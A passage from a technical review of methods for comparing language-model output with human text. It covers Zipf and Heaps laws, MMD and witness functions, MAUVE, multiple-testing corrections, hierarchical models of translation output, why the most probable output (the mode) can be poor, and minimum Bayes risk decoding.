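| LSTM, ancestral sampling | 49.3 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Trigram, ancestral sampling | not reported | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.005 |
| Trigram, beam sampling | not reported | 0.214 | 0.490 | 0.251 |

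The LSTM had twice the transformer's perplexity, yet it matched real text better on length and stopwords. The transformer's output lengths were nearly right under ancestral sampling but badly wrong under beam sampling. These results suggest that the decoding rule makes outputs too short, whereas other researchers had blamed the way language models calculate probabilities.

The trigram model shows that a check on word counts establishes little. It copies short sequences from its training data, so it should pass almost any check on the frequencies of single words, pairs or triples. Its worst error on any single word's frequency was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the transformer. But it did much worse than the transformer on the share of stopwords in each text. A model can use "the" at the right rate overall but spread it too evenly or too unevenly across documents, and pooled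 counts don't measure that.

Vocabulary growth is better at detecting repetition. According to Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text grows roughly as its length to a power below 1. If the power were 0.5, a text four times as long would have only twice as many distinct words. Meister and Cotterell found that the transformers came closest to the curve for real text, especially with nucleus sampling, but introduced too few new words as texts got longer. This fits other researchers' observation that such models started to repeat themselves. Vocabulary growth does not measure whether the new words make sense.

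### Word-frequency laws

According to Zipf's law, the best-known regularity of this kind, the frequency of the word with rank $r$ is roughly proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1. The tenth most common word therefore appears about a tenth as often as the most common. The law would make a poor check by itself, because randomly typed text also follows it.

Linguists have known this since the 1950s, and Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives it in full. Suppose each keystroke is a space with probability $q$ and otherwise one of $m$ equally likely letters. A particular word of $k$ letters then has probability

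$$\frac{q(1-q)^{k-1}}{m^k}.$$

With 26 letters and $q = 0.2$, adding a letter makes each particular word 32.5 times rarer, while the number of possible words grows 26-fold. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 32.5 each time rank rises by a factor of about 26, which gives $\alpha = \ln 32.5/\ln 26 \approx 1.07$. A check on word length would quickly distinguish this text from ordinary writing, since one is its most common word length and accounts for a fifth of its words.

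Real text doesn't follow Zipf's law very closely either. Meister and Cotterell measured a distance of 0.148 between Wikipedia and its best-fitting Zipf curve. Their worst text, from the trigram model with beam sampling, was closer to its own best-fitting curve, at 0.119, but its distance from Wikipedia's word frequencies was 0.251, the largest of any model. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compares random texts directly with real ones using three statistical tests, which distinguish them even when the random texts take their parameters from the real text. So model output should be compared with real data rather than with a law that the data only roughly follow.

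More detailed versions of the law can still be informative. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, fitted one slope to the 2,000 most common words in a collection and another to the rest. They compared human and model text in nine collections. In eight, Llama 3 had rewritten human documents, and in the ninth, people and ChatGPT had answered the same questions. The slope for common words was flatter in the models' text in all but one collection, and the slope for rarer words was steeper in all nine. In a collection of forum answers, for example, the slope for common words was 1.06 in the human text and 0.95 in the model's, while the slope for rarer words was 1.65 in the human text and 1.85 in the model's. The models apparently used common words more evenly and rare words less. A single slope could hide this, because the two changes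 go in opposite directions.

Most of this evidence comes from rewrites, which keep much of a human author's content. The ChatGPT comparison avoids that problem. In it, the first slope barely changed (1.02 to 1.01), while the second rose from 1.70 to 1.79. But the comparison used 58,500 human answers and only 26,900 from ChatGPT, and fitted slopes vary with collection size. Differences in text length can also distort comparisons. Huang and colleagues found a higher ratio of distinct words to total words in the models' documents, but this ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, and their rewrites of scientific papers were about 15% shorter than the originals.

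### Letting an algorithm choose the statistic

All of these statistics require someone to guess where the model might be wrong. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the guess with a search over a large family of functions, each of which assigns a number to a text. The MMD is the largest difference, across the family, between a function's average on real text and its average on generated text.

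The family comes from a kernel $k(x,y)$, which scores the similarity of two items. A common choice is $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are lists of numbers describing the two texts. It equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $h$. For such kernels the search has an exact solution. With $m$ real texts $x_i$ and $n$ generated texts $y_j$, the estimate is

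$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j).$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two real texts, 0.40 between two generated texts, and 0.25 between a real and a generated text. Then the squared MMD is $0.30 + 0.40 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.20$. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the squared MMD would be near zero.

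The function that shows the largest difference is called the witness function:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j k(x,y_j).$$

The witness function is positive where real items are more common than generated ones and negative where they are less common. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) uses it to criticize models by examining the items where it is most extreme.

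They tried this on an early kind of generative network trained on handwritten digits. Random samples from it looked fine, but the test rejected the model for every digit, and the 2s and 3s it overproduced most looked alike. To check that the problem wasn't one unlucky network, they trained 1,500 networks from different random starts and took one image from each. The tests again rejected every digit, and the witness functions showed consistent mistakes, such as a 0 in place of a 7. A deeper network mostly drew the right digits, but some of the digits it overproduced faded in and out. With text, one would read the documents where the witness function is most negative.

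The MMD is poor at detecting rare faults, however serious. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light while leaving out two extreme outliers. The fitted model could hardly have produced those two values, yet the test on all 66 gave a p-value of about 0.5. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) explains the arithmetic behind such failures. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of one set comes from a faulty source $S$ and the rest matches the reference distribution $B$, then

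$$\text{MMD}^2 = \epsilon^2\,\text{MMD}^2(S,B).$$

A model that produces gibberish 1% of the time therefore has a squared MMD 10,000 times smaller than one that always does. The witness function is only 100 times smaller, so it may still help locate the fault. But someone worried about a rare failure would do better with a statistic designed for it, such as the longest repeated passage in any document.

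Researchers can also train the witness function. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) learn it on one part of the data and test it on another, which controls the rate of false alarms. In their experiments, this detected differences about as well as the MMD or better. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that a classifier trained to separate the two sets can be used in the same way. Its accuracy on new data can serve as the test statistic, though a test based on continuous scores is more sensitive than one based on yes-or-no labels. A language model could similarly read samples of both kinds and describe possible differences, for instance that generated stories more often end with a moral. We would then have to test each proposed difference on texts that the language model had not read.

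### Grammar in different kinds of writing

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, combined the MMD with features chosen by linguists. They described each text by the frequencies of 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, adjectives before nouns, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development"). They compared seven instruction-tuned models with people in five registers (varieties of language tied to a situation): conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. For each human text, a model wrote its own version from a description of the text's content or setting, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. Each comparison used 600 texts per side.

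They repeatedly compared two separate samples of human text to see how much the distance varies by chance. The squared MMD between these samples was at most about 0.0025, and every model's distance from human text exceeded this in every register. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt sometimes reduced the distance, but never to the human range. A Qwen model came closest to human text on conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest on academic papers and how-to articles. Larger models were not consistently closer.

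The overall distance doesn't show how generated text differs from human text, so Nieth and colleagues also examined the features one by one. All the models used longer words than people did in every register, and nearly all used more nominalizations. In four of the five registers, the models' texts also tended to vary less from one another than human texts did. Such patterns are harder to detect when registers are combined. A simple classifier using the 67 features distinguished human from generated text with 88% accuracy when trained on all registers together, and 92% to 99% when trained on one at a time.

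The study cut every text at about 400 tokens, so it did not check length or endings. The gap was especially large for conversation, but that comparison was between dialogue written on request and transcripts of people talking. People asked to write a conversation might also have written something unlike a transcript.

### Comparing meaning

Grammatical features mostly ignore what a text is about. An alternative is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text, with similar texts close together. The best-known score of this kind is MAUVE, which the first section mentioned briefly. It pools the embeddings of real and generated texts, sorts them into clusters, and counts what share of each set falls in each cluster. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists of shares, MAUVE forms mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ and plots the points

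$$\Big(e^{-c\,D(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

for all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where $D$ is the KL divergence and $c$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 when the shares are identical.

Suppose real texts split evenly between two clusters, while generated texts split 80 to 20. An equal mixture of the two sets splits 65 to 35. The divergence from this mixture is 0.054 for the generated texts and 0.047 for the real ones. With $c = 5$, these divergences give the point (0.76, 0.79). The first coordinate falls when the model generates kinds of text that people don't write, and the second falls when it fails to generate kinds that they do. Comparing each set with the mixture keeps the divergences finite even when one set has no texts in some cluster.

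Nieth and colleagues note that MAUVE agrees closely with human judgments, but object that people can't interpret the embeddings it uses. MAUVE also can't detect differences within a cluster or anything the embedding leaves out.

Differences in subject matter can also dominate a comparison of embeddings. Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, controlled for this by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase reviews from an accommodation booking site and then paraphrase its own paraphrases. If the model wrote like the reviewers, the first paraphrase should change the pattern of the texts about as much as the second. In their tests it did not, so rewording alone does not explain the difference between the model's writing and the reviewers'.

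Before choosing any of these measures, one has to decide which differences matter. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers often talked about the "distribution" or "diversity" of outputs, but had no shared way of measuring either for text. One described asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many different plots, all with a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wondered whether those stories counted as similar. They might pass a check for varied plots but would fail one for varied names.

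Reif and colleagues then built a tool that merges many outputs into one graph of shared and diverging phrases. In three online studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, but they were better at identifying specific differences when they read a plain list. Reading samples is therefore still a sensible way to find features to check, as long as the formal check uses fresh samples.

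### Running many checks

With so many possible features, it is tempting to test them all. But a perfect model has a 5% chance of failing any one calibrated check at the 5% level. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

With 67 independent checks at the 5% level, one for each of the linguists' features, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. The features overlap in what they measure, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still far above 5%. A single test on all 67 features together, such as the MMD, avoids this problem.

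If separate results are needed, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks. With 20 checks, a p-value must be at most 0.0025 to count as a failure, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This makes real faults harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the failures reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and reports that one and all the smaller ones as failures.

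Lloyd and Ghahramani used this procedure when they checked regression models on 13 series of measurements. For one type of model, eight p-values were 0.00 to two decimals and the ninth smallest was 0.02. The threshold for the ninth was $9 \times 0.05/13 \approx 0.035$, so that check counted as a failure. It would have passed under Bonferroni's correction, which sets the threshold at about 0.004. Either correction works only if the analyst counts every check, including those that passed and went unreported.

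### When every model fails

A larger sample creates a different problem because, as the previous section showed, even a slight error leads to rejection when there is enough held-out text. Meister and Cotterell warned of this. With a million texts on each side, all of their distances were significant at the 0.001 level, from the LSTM's 0.008 on stopwords to its 0.516 on length under beam sampling, so the p-values did not distinguish the small error from the large one.

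With two samples of a million texts each, a 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis that they share a distribution when the distance between them is above about 0.002. With 1,000 texts in each sample the threshold is about 0.06, and with 100 it is about 0.19. The LSTM's distance of 0.014 on length under ancestral sampling would usually pass with 1,000 texts, while the beam-sampling distance would fail even with 100. A significance test can't determine whether 0.014 is acceptable, because that depends on what the text is for.

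Mimno and Blei (2011) gave an early example in *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models*, which proposed using predictive checks to find where a topic model needs improving. The R package tidytopics now implements their approach. They had already tried the idea in a workshop paper, *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, on 543,112 speeches given in the House of Commons between 1830 and 1891. Their model assumed that word frequencies within each topic stay constant over time. To check this, they measured how strongly the words within each topic depended on the date, and compared the result with replicates in which there was no such dependence.

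With 300 topics, the real values were on average about 80 standard deviations above the replicates, so chance could not explain the misfit. But the dependence was fairly modest. The replicates still averaged 81% of the real value, because sparse word counts produce some apparent dependence anyway. Ranking the words by how much each contributed to the misfit is far more useful to a historian than the number of standard deviations. In a topic about naval ships, the words that contributed most included "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden", because the navy had replaced its wooden ships with ironclads.

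A baseline made from two samples of the same human text, like the one Nieth and colleagues used, doesn't measure practical importance either. It shrinks as the samples grow, so even a trivial difference will eventually exceed it. A more useful baseline is the distance between two groups of people doing the same job, such as reporters at two newspapers, which approaches a fixed value as the samples grow. If a model is closer to one newspaper than the two newspapers are to each other, its error is smaller than a difference readers already accept between human writers.

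## How can hierarchical models compare generated text with human text?

A hierarchical model can describe a language model's output and the text of two newspapers together. The posterior for each collection's parameters shows how far apart the three collections are and how precisely the data determine those gaps. We can then judge the language model's error against the difference between the two newspapers.

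Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, applied this method to neural machine translation, where researchers had found several puzzling faults. Translations were too short, and beam search produced worse translations when it searched more thoroughly, a problem known as the beam search curse. The most probable translation (the mode of the distribution) was often an empty string. Most explanations blamed the models or their training. But the evidence came mainly from attempts to find the mode, so it did not show whether the distributions themselves were faulty.

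### Three groups of translations

Eikema and Aziz trained transformers to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. They had about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and very few for the other two. They left out label smoothing, a common adjustment that moves a little probability away from the correct token during training, so their results apply to models trained simply to maximise the likelihood of the data.

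For each language pair, they held out 6,000 sentence pairs and compared three groups of translations of those sentences: the human reference translations, ancestral samples from the model, and beam search outputs. Since all three groups translate the same sentences, differences in subject matter can't explain the gaps between them.

They compared each of the three groups with the training data on four features: sentence length, single tokens (unigrams), pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams), and skip-bigrams, which are pairs of tokens in the order they occur, whether or not they are neighbours. "The cat sat" has two bigrams, "the cat" and "cat sat". Its skip-bigrams are those two pairs and "the sat".

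### A model of sentence length

The length analysis starts by fitting a Gamma-Poisson model to the training data. If $y_i$ is the number of tokens in sentence $i$, then

$$\alpha \sim \text{Exp}(1),\quad \beta \sim \text{Exp}(10),\quad \lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha,\beta),\quad y_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i).$$

The sentences' Poisson rates $\lambda_i$ have a mean of $\alpha/\beta$. The fit gives $\mu$, the expected rate in the training data, which is in effect the average sentence length. Each group $g$ then gets a similar model, with $\mu$ as a fixed number:

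$$\eta \sim \text{Exp}(1),\quad s_g \sim \text{Exp}(\eta),\quad \lambda_{gi} \sim \text{Gamma}(s_g,\,1/\mu),\quad y_{gi} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{gi}).$$

The mean of a Gamma distribution is its first parameter divided by its second, so the mean length in group $g$ is $s_g\mu$. The scalar $s_g$ is the group's mean length relative to the training data, and all three scalars depend on the shared parameter $\eta$.

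If training sentences averaged 25 tokens, scalars of 1.00 for the references, 0.98 for the samples and 0.88 for beam search would give mean lengths of 25, 24.5 and 22 tokens. With 6,000 sentences in each group, the posterior for each scalar would have a standard deviation of about 0.01. The posteriors for references and samples would overlap, while the posterior for beam search would lie well below both. Partial pooling would noticeably change these estimates only if a group had very few sentences.

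### One scalar for both mean and spread

The scalar also controls how much the lengths vary. Under this model, the variance of the lengths in a group is

$$\text{Var}(y_{gi}) = s_g\mu + s_g\mu^2 = (1+\mu)\, s_g\mu.$$

With $\mu = 25$, the variance must be 26 times the mean in every group, which gives the references a standard deviation of about 25 tokens. Real sentence lengths usually vary much less. In the earlier Poisson example, the variance of the 200 sentence lengths was only about seven times their mean.

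This restriction can distort the comparison, because the scalar is fitted to the whole distribution of lengths, not just their average. Suppose the references average 25 tokens, but their lengths follow a Gamma-Poisson distribution with the more realistic shape of 3.5. The best-fitting scalar is then about 1.30, which implies a mean of 32. If beam search outputs average 22 tokens with the same shape, their scalar is about 1.19, so a 12% shortfall in mean length looks like 9%. If their lengths also vary less, with a shape of 10, the scalar is about 1.27 and the shortfall looks like only 2%.

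A predictive check on the analysis model can reveal the problem. For these invented references, the fitted model would generate lengths with a variance of about 840, while the real variance is 204. Eikema and Aziz did compare simulated with observed lengths on their first four moments, which cover the mean, the variance, the lopsidedness and the weight of the extremes. They report that the model fitted well, though without giving figures. A safer analysis would give each group its own mean $m_g$ and its own shape $k_g$:

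$$\lambda_{gi} \sim \text{Gamma}(k_g,\; k_g/m_g).$$

A group could then be shorter than the references, or less varied, or both, and the posterior would show which.

The main result on length doesn't depend on this model. Müller and Sennrich (2021) simply averaged the lengths of translations for four other language pairs in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. They ran beam search with and without length normalisation, a standard correction that stops the search from favouring short outputs.

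| Mean length in tokens | Human | One sample | Beam search, normalised | Beam search, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish to Esperanto | 11.91 | 11.73 | 11.61 | 11.21 |
| Azerbaijani to English | 15.54 | 15.15 | 14.45 | 13.62 |
| Belarusian to Russian | 8.41 | 8.29 | 8.23 | 8.20 |
| German to French | 20.19 | 19.99 | 19.62 | 19.08 |

The samples are 1% to 3% shorter than the human translations. Beam search translations are even shorter in every case, by up to 12% without the correction.

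### Models of words and word order

For token frequencies, Eikema and Aziz used Dirichlet-multinomial models. A multinomial distribution gives the counts that result from drawing tokens with fixed shares, and a Dirichlet distribution generates lists of shares that add up to 1. In the training data, $u$ is a token and $b$ is the token that follows it:

$$\theta \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha),\quad u \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta),\qquad \psi_u \sim \text{Dir}(\beta),\quad b \mid u \sim \text{Multinomial}(\psi_u).$$

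Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are new parameters, both with $\text{Gamma}(1,1)$ priors. The model has one distribution for single tokens and one for each possible first token of a pair, so a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens requires 30,001 distributions. The distributions for pairs share a prior, which helps when the first token is rare. The skip-bigram model has the same form.

The next step is to take the expected values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ after fitting the training data and rescale each to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. With $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ for the rescaled values, the models for group $g$ are

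$$\theta_g \sim \text{Dir}(s_g\,\bar\alpha),\quad u_g \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_g),\qquad \psi_g \sim \text{Dir}(m_g\,\bar\beta),\quad b_g \mid u_g \sim \text{Multinomial}(\psi_g).$$

The higher the scalars $s_g$ and $m_g$, the more closely a group agrees with the training data. The groups again share priors on these scalars. Suppose a token's share in the training data is 60%. Under the model, the group's share would typically differ from that by about 15 percentage points if $s_g = 10$, but by only about 1.5 points if $s_g = 1{,}000$.

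Even the human references don't match the training data exactly, so a good model's samples should have about the same scalar as the references. But two groups can have equal scalars without being alike. For example, three tokens might have training shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A group with 65%, 25% and 10% is as far from those shares as a group with 55%, 35% and 10%, but the two groups are even further from each other. To check that the hierarchical models described the data, Eikema and Aziz compared simulated with observed frequencies, measuring the size of the errors and whether the tokens kept the same order from common to rare.

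### Samples and beam search compared

The length posteriors for the samples overlapped a fair amount with those for the references, while beam search differed from the references in almost all cases, usually by producing shorter translations. On tokens and pairs of tokens, the references usually agreed best with the training data, followed by the samples. Beam search agreed least for nearly all features and language pairs, even where the samples agreed as well as the references.

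This is good evidence that beam search caused much of the bias that researchers had attributed to the models. It is weaker evidence that the models translated well, because none of the features depends on the source sentence. A system that ignored its input and returned random human sentences from the training data would match the references on all four. Eikema and Aziz therefore also scored the samples against the reference translations (results below).

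They also measured how widely the models spread their probability by drawing 1,000 samples for each source sentence and adding up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out sentences, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, it fell to between 6.9% and 9.1% for German and below 1% for Sinhala and Nepali, where the test text was unlike the training text. For 37% of the held-out sentences translated from English to German, all 1,000 samples were different.

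Because probability is spread so thinly, the model may rarely sample the translation that beam search picks. That translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54.3% to 92.2% of held-out sentences, but for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences in the Sinhala and Nepali test sets. If a translation never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability is probably below 0.3%.

The empty string was also rare. At least one of the 1,000 samples was empty for between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences, and those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty samples each. This is a small fault, and far less alarming than the finding that the most probable translation is often empty.

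### Why the mode can be bad when the distribution is good

An output can be more probable than any other and still be improbable. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a simple argument that even a perfectly trained model can have a terrible mode. Suppose an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, but that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good output then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one has probability $\epsilon/10$, so a bad output is the mode whenever

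$$\epsilon > \frac{10}{N+10}.$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the training data would have to be bad for the most likely translation to be bad. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ good abstracts, which lowers the threshold to about $8\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most likely abstract would be bad, even though the model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion samples.

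A mode can also look better than the distribution. Suppose that every word in a collection of 100-word stories has an independent 10% chance of a spelling mistake. A perfect model's samples would contain ten mistakes on average, and fewer than one in 30,000 would contain none. (Yoshida and colleagues put that chance at $10^{-100}$, but $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003.) The mode would have no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. So the quality of the mode, good or bad, doesn't show how good the distribution is.

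Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact modes of real models. A Chinese-to-English translation system had an empty mode for 57.7% of inputs. LLaMA-7B, a general language model without post-training, had one for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. In all of these models, empty modes were more common when the inputs or reference answers were longer. In the translation system, the empty output became less probable as the input got longer, but the probability of each good translation fell faster.

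For one headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation system gave the empty string a log-probability of −7.91, so sampling would produce it about once in 2,700 draws. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," was good, but its log-probability was −9.60, making it about five times less likely than the empty string. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length allowed a full sentence. They conclude that searching for probable text can work after ruling out degenerate outputs.

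Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, offers a further explanation that doesn't require noisy data. He argues that a model spreads its probability widely because it has to generalise to inputs it has never seen. On this view, good modes are possible, but there is no reason to expect them.

The mode still matters to users when a product uses beam search, because they then read text close to the mode. Faults in that text are faults in the product, but fixing them may require a new decoding rule rather than a new model.

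### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If neither the mode nor a random sample makes a good answer, one can still choose using the whole distribution. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding needs a utility function $u(y,h)$, which measures how good the candidate $h$ would be if $y$ were the ideal answer. In translation, this can be any metric that compares a translation with a reference. Nobody knows the ideal answer in advance, so MBR averages over the answers that the model considers possible:

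$$y^* = \arg\max_h\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)},h\big), \qquad y^{(s)} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

In the simplest version, the $S$ samples are also the candidates. Suppose we draw four reasonable translations and one empty string. Any two translations have a similarity of 0.7, the empty string has a similarity of 0 to each translation, and each output has a similarity of 1 to itself. Each translation scores $(1 + 3\times0.7 + 0)/5 = 0.62$, while the empty string scores 0.20. Counting how often each output occurs could not separate the translations from the empty string, since all five outputs occur once.

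Choosing the mode is a special case of the same rule. If $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of a candidate is its probability. Aboulalaâ points out that this utility treats every text other than the ideal one as equally bad. For example, a translation with one word changed gets the same score as an empty page.

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples per sentence. Their utility was METEOR, an overlap metric that also gives some credit for matching stems and synonyms. The table shows average METEOR scores for both translation directions. For the last column, they used the human reference to pick the best of the 30 samples, which shows how good the best available choice was.

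| Language and test text | Beam search | One sample | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, news | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, held-out | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Sinhala and Nepali, other text | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Single samples always scored below beam search on average, but most were clearly related to the source sentence, which the length and frequency checks could not show. MBR did much better than a single sample. It beat beam search in all four Sinhala and Nepali directions on held-out text, but on the other text it did so only when translating out of English. It did worse than beam search for German. The test also favours MBR, because the same metric was used to choose the translations and to grade them.

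In a follow-up study, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) tested up to 1,005 candidate translations per sentence. Quality generally kept rising with more candidates and more samples, so MBR has no equivalent of the beam search curse. They chose translations with one metric, BEER, and graded them with both BEER and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, to detect overfitting. When translating from English, their best version scored higher than beam search on BEER for all three languages (German, Romanian and Nepali). On BLEU, it scored higher for Romanian and Nepali but lower for German.

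The main drawback is the amount of computation: comparing 405 candidates with 405 samples takes 164,025 calls to the utility function for each sentence. Their faster "coarse-to-fine" method first ranks the candidates with a simple word-overlap score, then uses the utility function to compare only the best 50 with 100 samples, which takes 5,000 calls. Even so, translating an English-to-German test set took about 8,800 seconds, compared with 194 for beam search. Most of that time was spent generating samples, and a developer could divide that work among several processors.

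The candidates in MBR can come from any source, including beam search, but the source matters for the samples that stand in for the ideal answer. Eikema and Aziz found that nucleus samples and beam search outputs gave biased estimates of a candidate's expected utility under the model, whereas ancestral samples give unbiased estimates by design.

MBR outputs are no more suitable than beam search outputs for checking the distribution, because Müller and Sennrich found that MBR outputs take on the biases of the utility function. In German-to-French translation, human translations averaged 20.19 tokens, while MBR outputs averaged 20.89 with one version of a character-matching metric and 18.02 with another. MBR also used common words too often, though less so than beam search. Sampling matched the human word frequencies best but gave the worst translations, so choosing a decoding rule by its statistical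 fit would have made the translations worse.

MBR clearly helped avoid outputs unlike the rest of the sample. Müller and Sennrich deliberately corrupted the training data with examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies too, compared with under 10% of the MBR outputs. On their ordinary test data, however, MBR approached the quality of beam search but did not exceed it.

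### Larger models and open-ended tasks

Chat models have narrower distributions than these translation systems. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. This helps explain why the decoding rule matters less for chat models. But even a branching factor of 1.2 leaves about 9,000 effective possibilities for a 50-token answer, so the mode may still be rare.

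The three-group comparison would need some changes for a chat model. Developers seldom publish the training data, so the comparison would have to use human answers to the same prompts instead. It would also help to group samples taken before post-training, samples taken after it, and answers generated at the product's settings separately. The analysis could then show at which stage the text starts to differ from human writing, though an outsider could not run it on a closed model.

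More probable answers aren't reliably better in recent models either. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested models from the Qwen and Olmo families with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across questions in the same benchmark, answers with higher probability were usually correct more often, possibly because easy questions lead to answers that are both confident and right. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness was centred on zero for every benchmark except a set of mathematics problems. Only this second comparison matters for a decoding rule, which has to choose among answers to one question.

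No method that looked for more probable answers consistently beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature. Zenn and Geiping also compared two ways of combining several low-temperature samples, and found that majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, worked better than giving more probable answers a larger vote. Majority voting is a form of MBR with a utility of 1 when two final answers agree and 0 when they don't. It works for questions with short answers but not for essays, because two essays almost never match.

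For longer answers, another language model can serve as the utility function. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, drew 30 answers to each prompt from five Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter judge model then scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the other answers in turn as references. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, selecting answers by these scores raised the win rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding. The gain was 1.7 points when the same judge scored answers without references, so comparing the samples with each other added to the improvement. Beam search lowered the win rate by 0.5 points.

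The choice of utility mattered a great deal. Replacing the judge with a similarity score based on embeddings produced answers that were 1.4 points worse than those from greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, so their method averages over a sharpened version of the model's distribution. To avoid drawing and judging 30 answers to every prompt, they trained the models on answers that MBR had chosen. With greedy decoding, the retrained models generally matched what the originals had achieved with MBR.

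MBR can go wrong when a prompt allows several kinds of answer. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR picked an answer that mixed the two, because that answer was fairly similar to everything in the sample. Similarly, the average of two separate clusters of numbers can fall in the empty space between them.

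To measure the problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of candidate answers that varied in one respect, such as emotion or format. They checked whether MBR's choice from the whole set was also its choice from only the answers of the same kind. It was in 36% of cases with one common similarity metric and 48% with another. They then changed the utility to give more weight to answers of the same kind, or to ignore those that were too different. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, these changes raised the win rate against GPT-4o by up to 13.7 percentage points.

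*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that can produce an answer outside the sample. It converts the sampled answers into a structure suited to the task and calculates the best answer in that form. For example, if the answers are numerical estimates and the loss is squared error, the best answer is their average, which may not be among them. The method outperformed MBR on the raw text in the reported experiments, but it only works for tasks whose answers can be converted this way.

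## How can topic, order and other hidden structure be checked?

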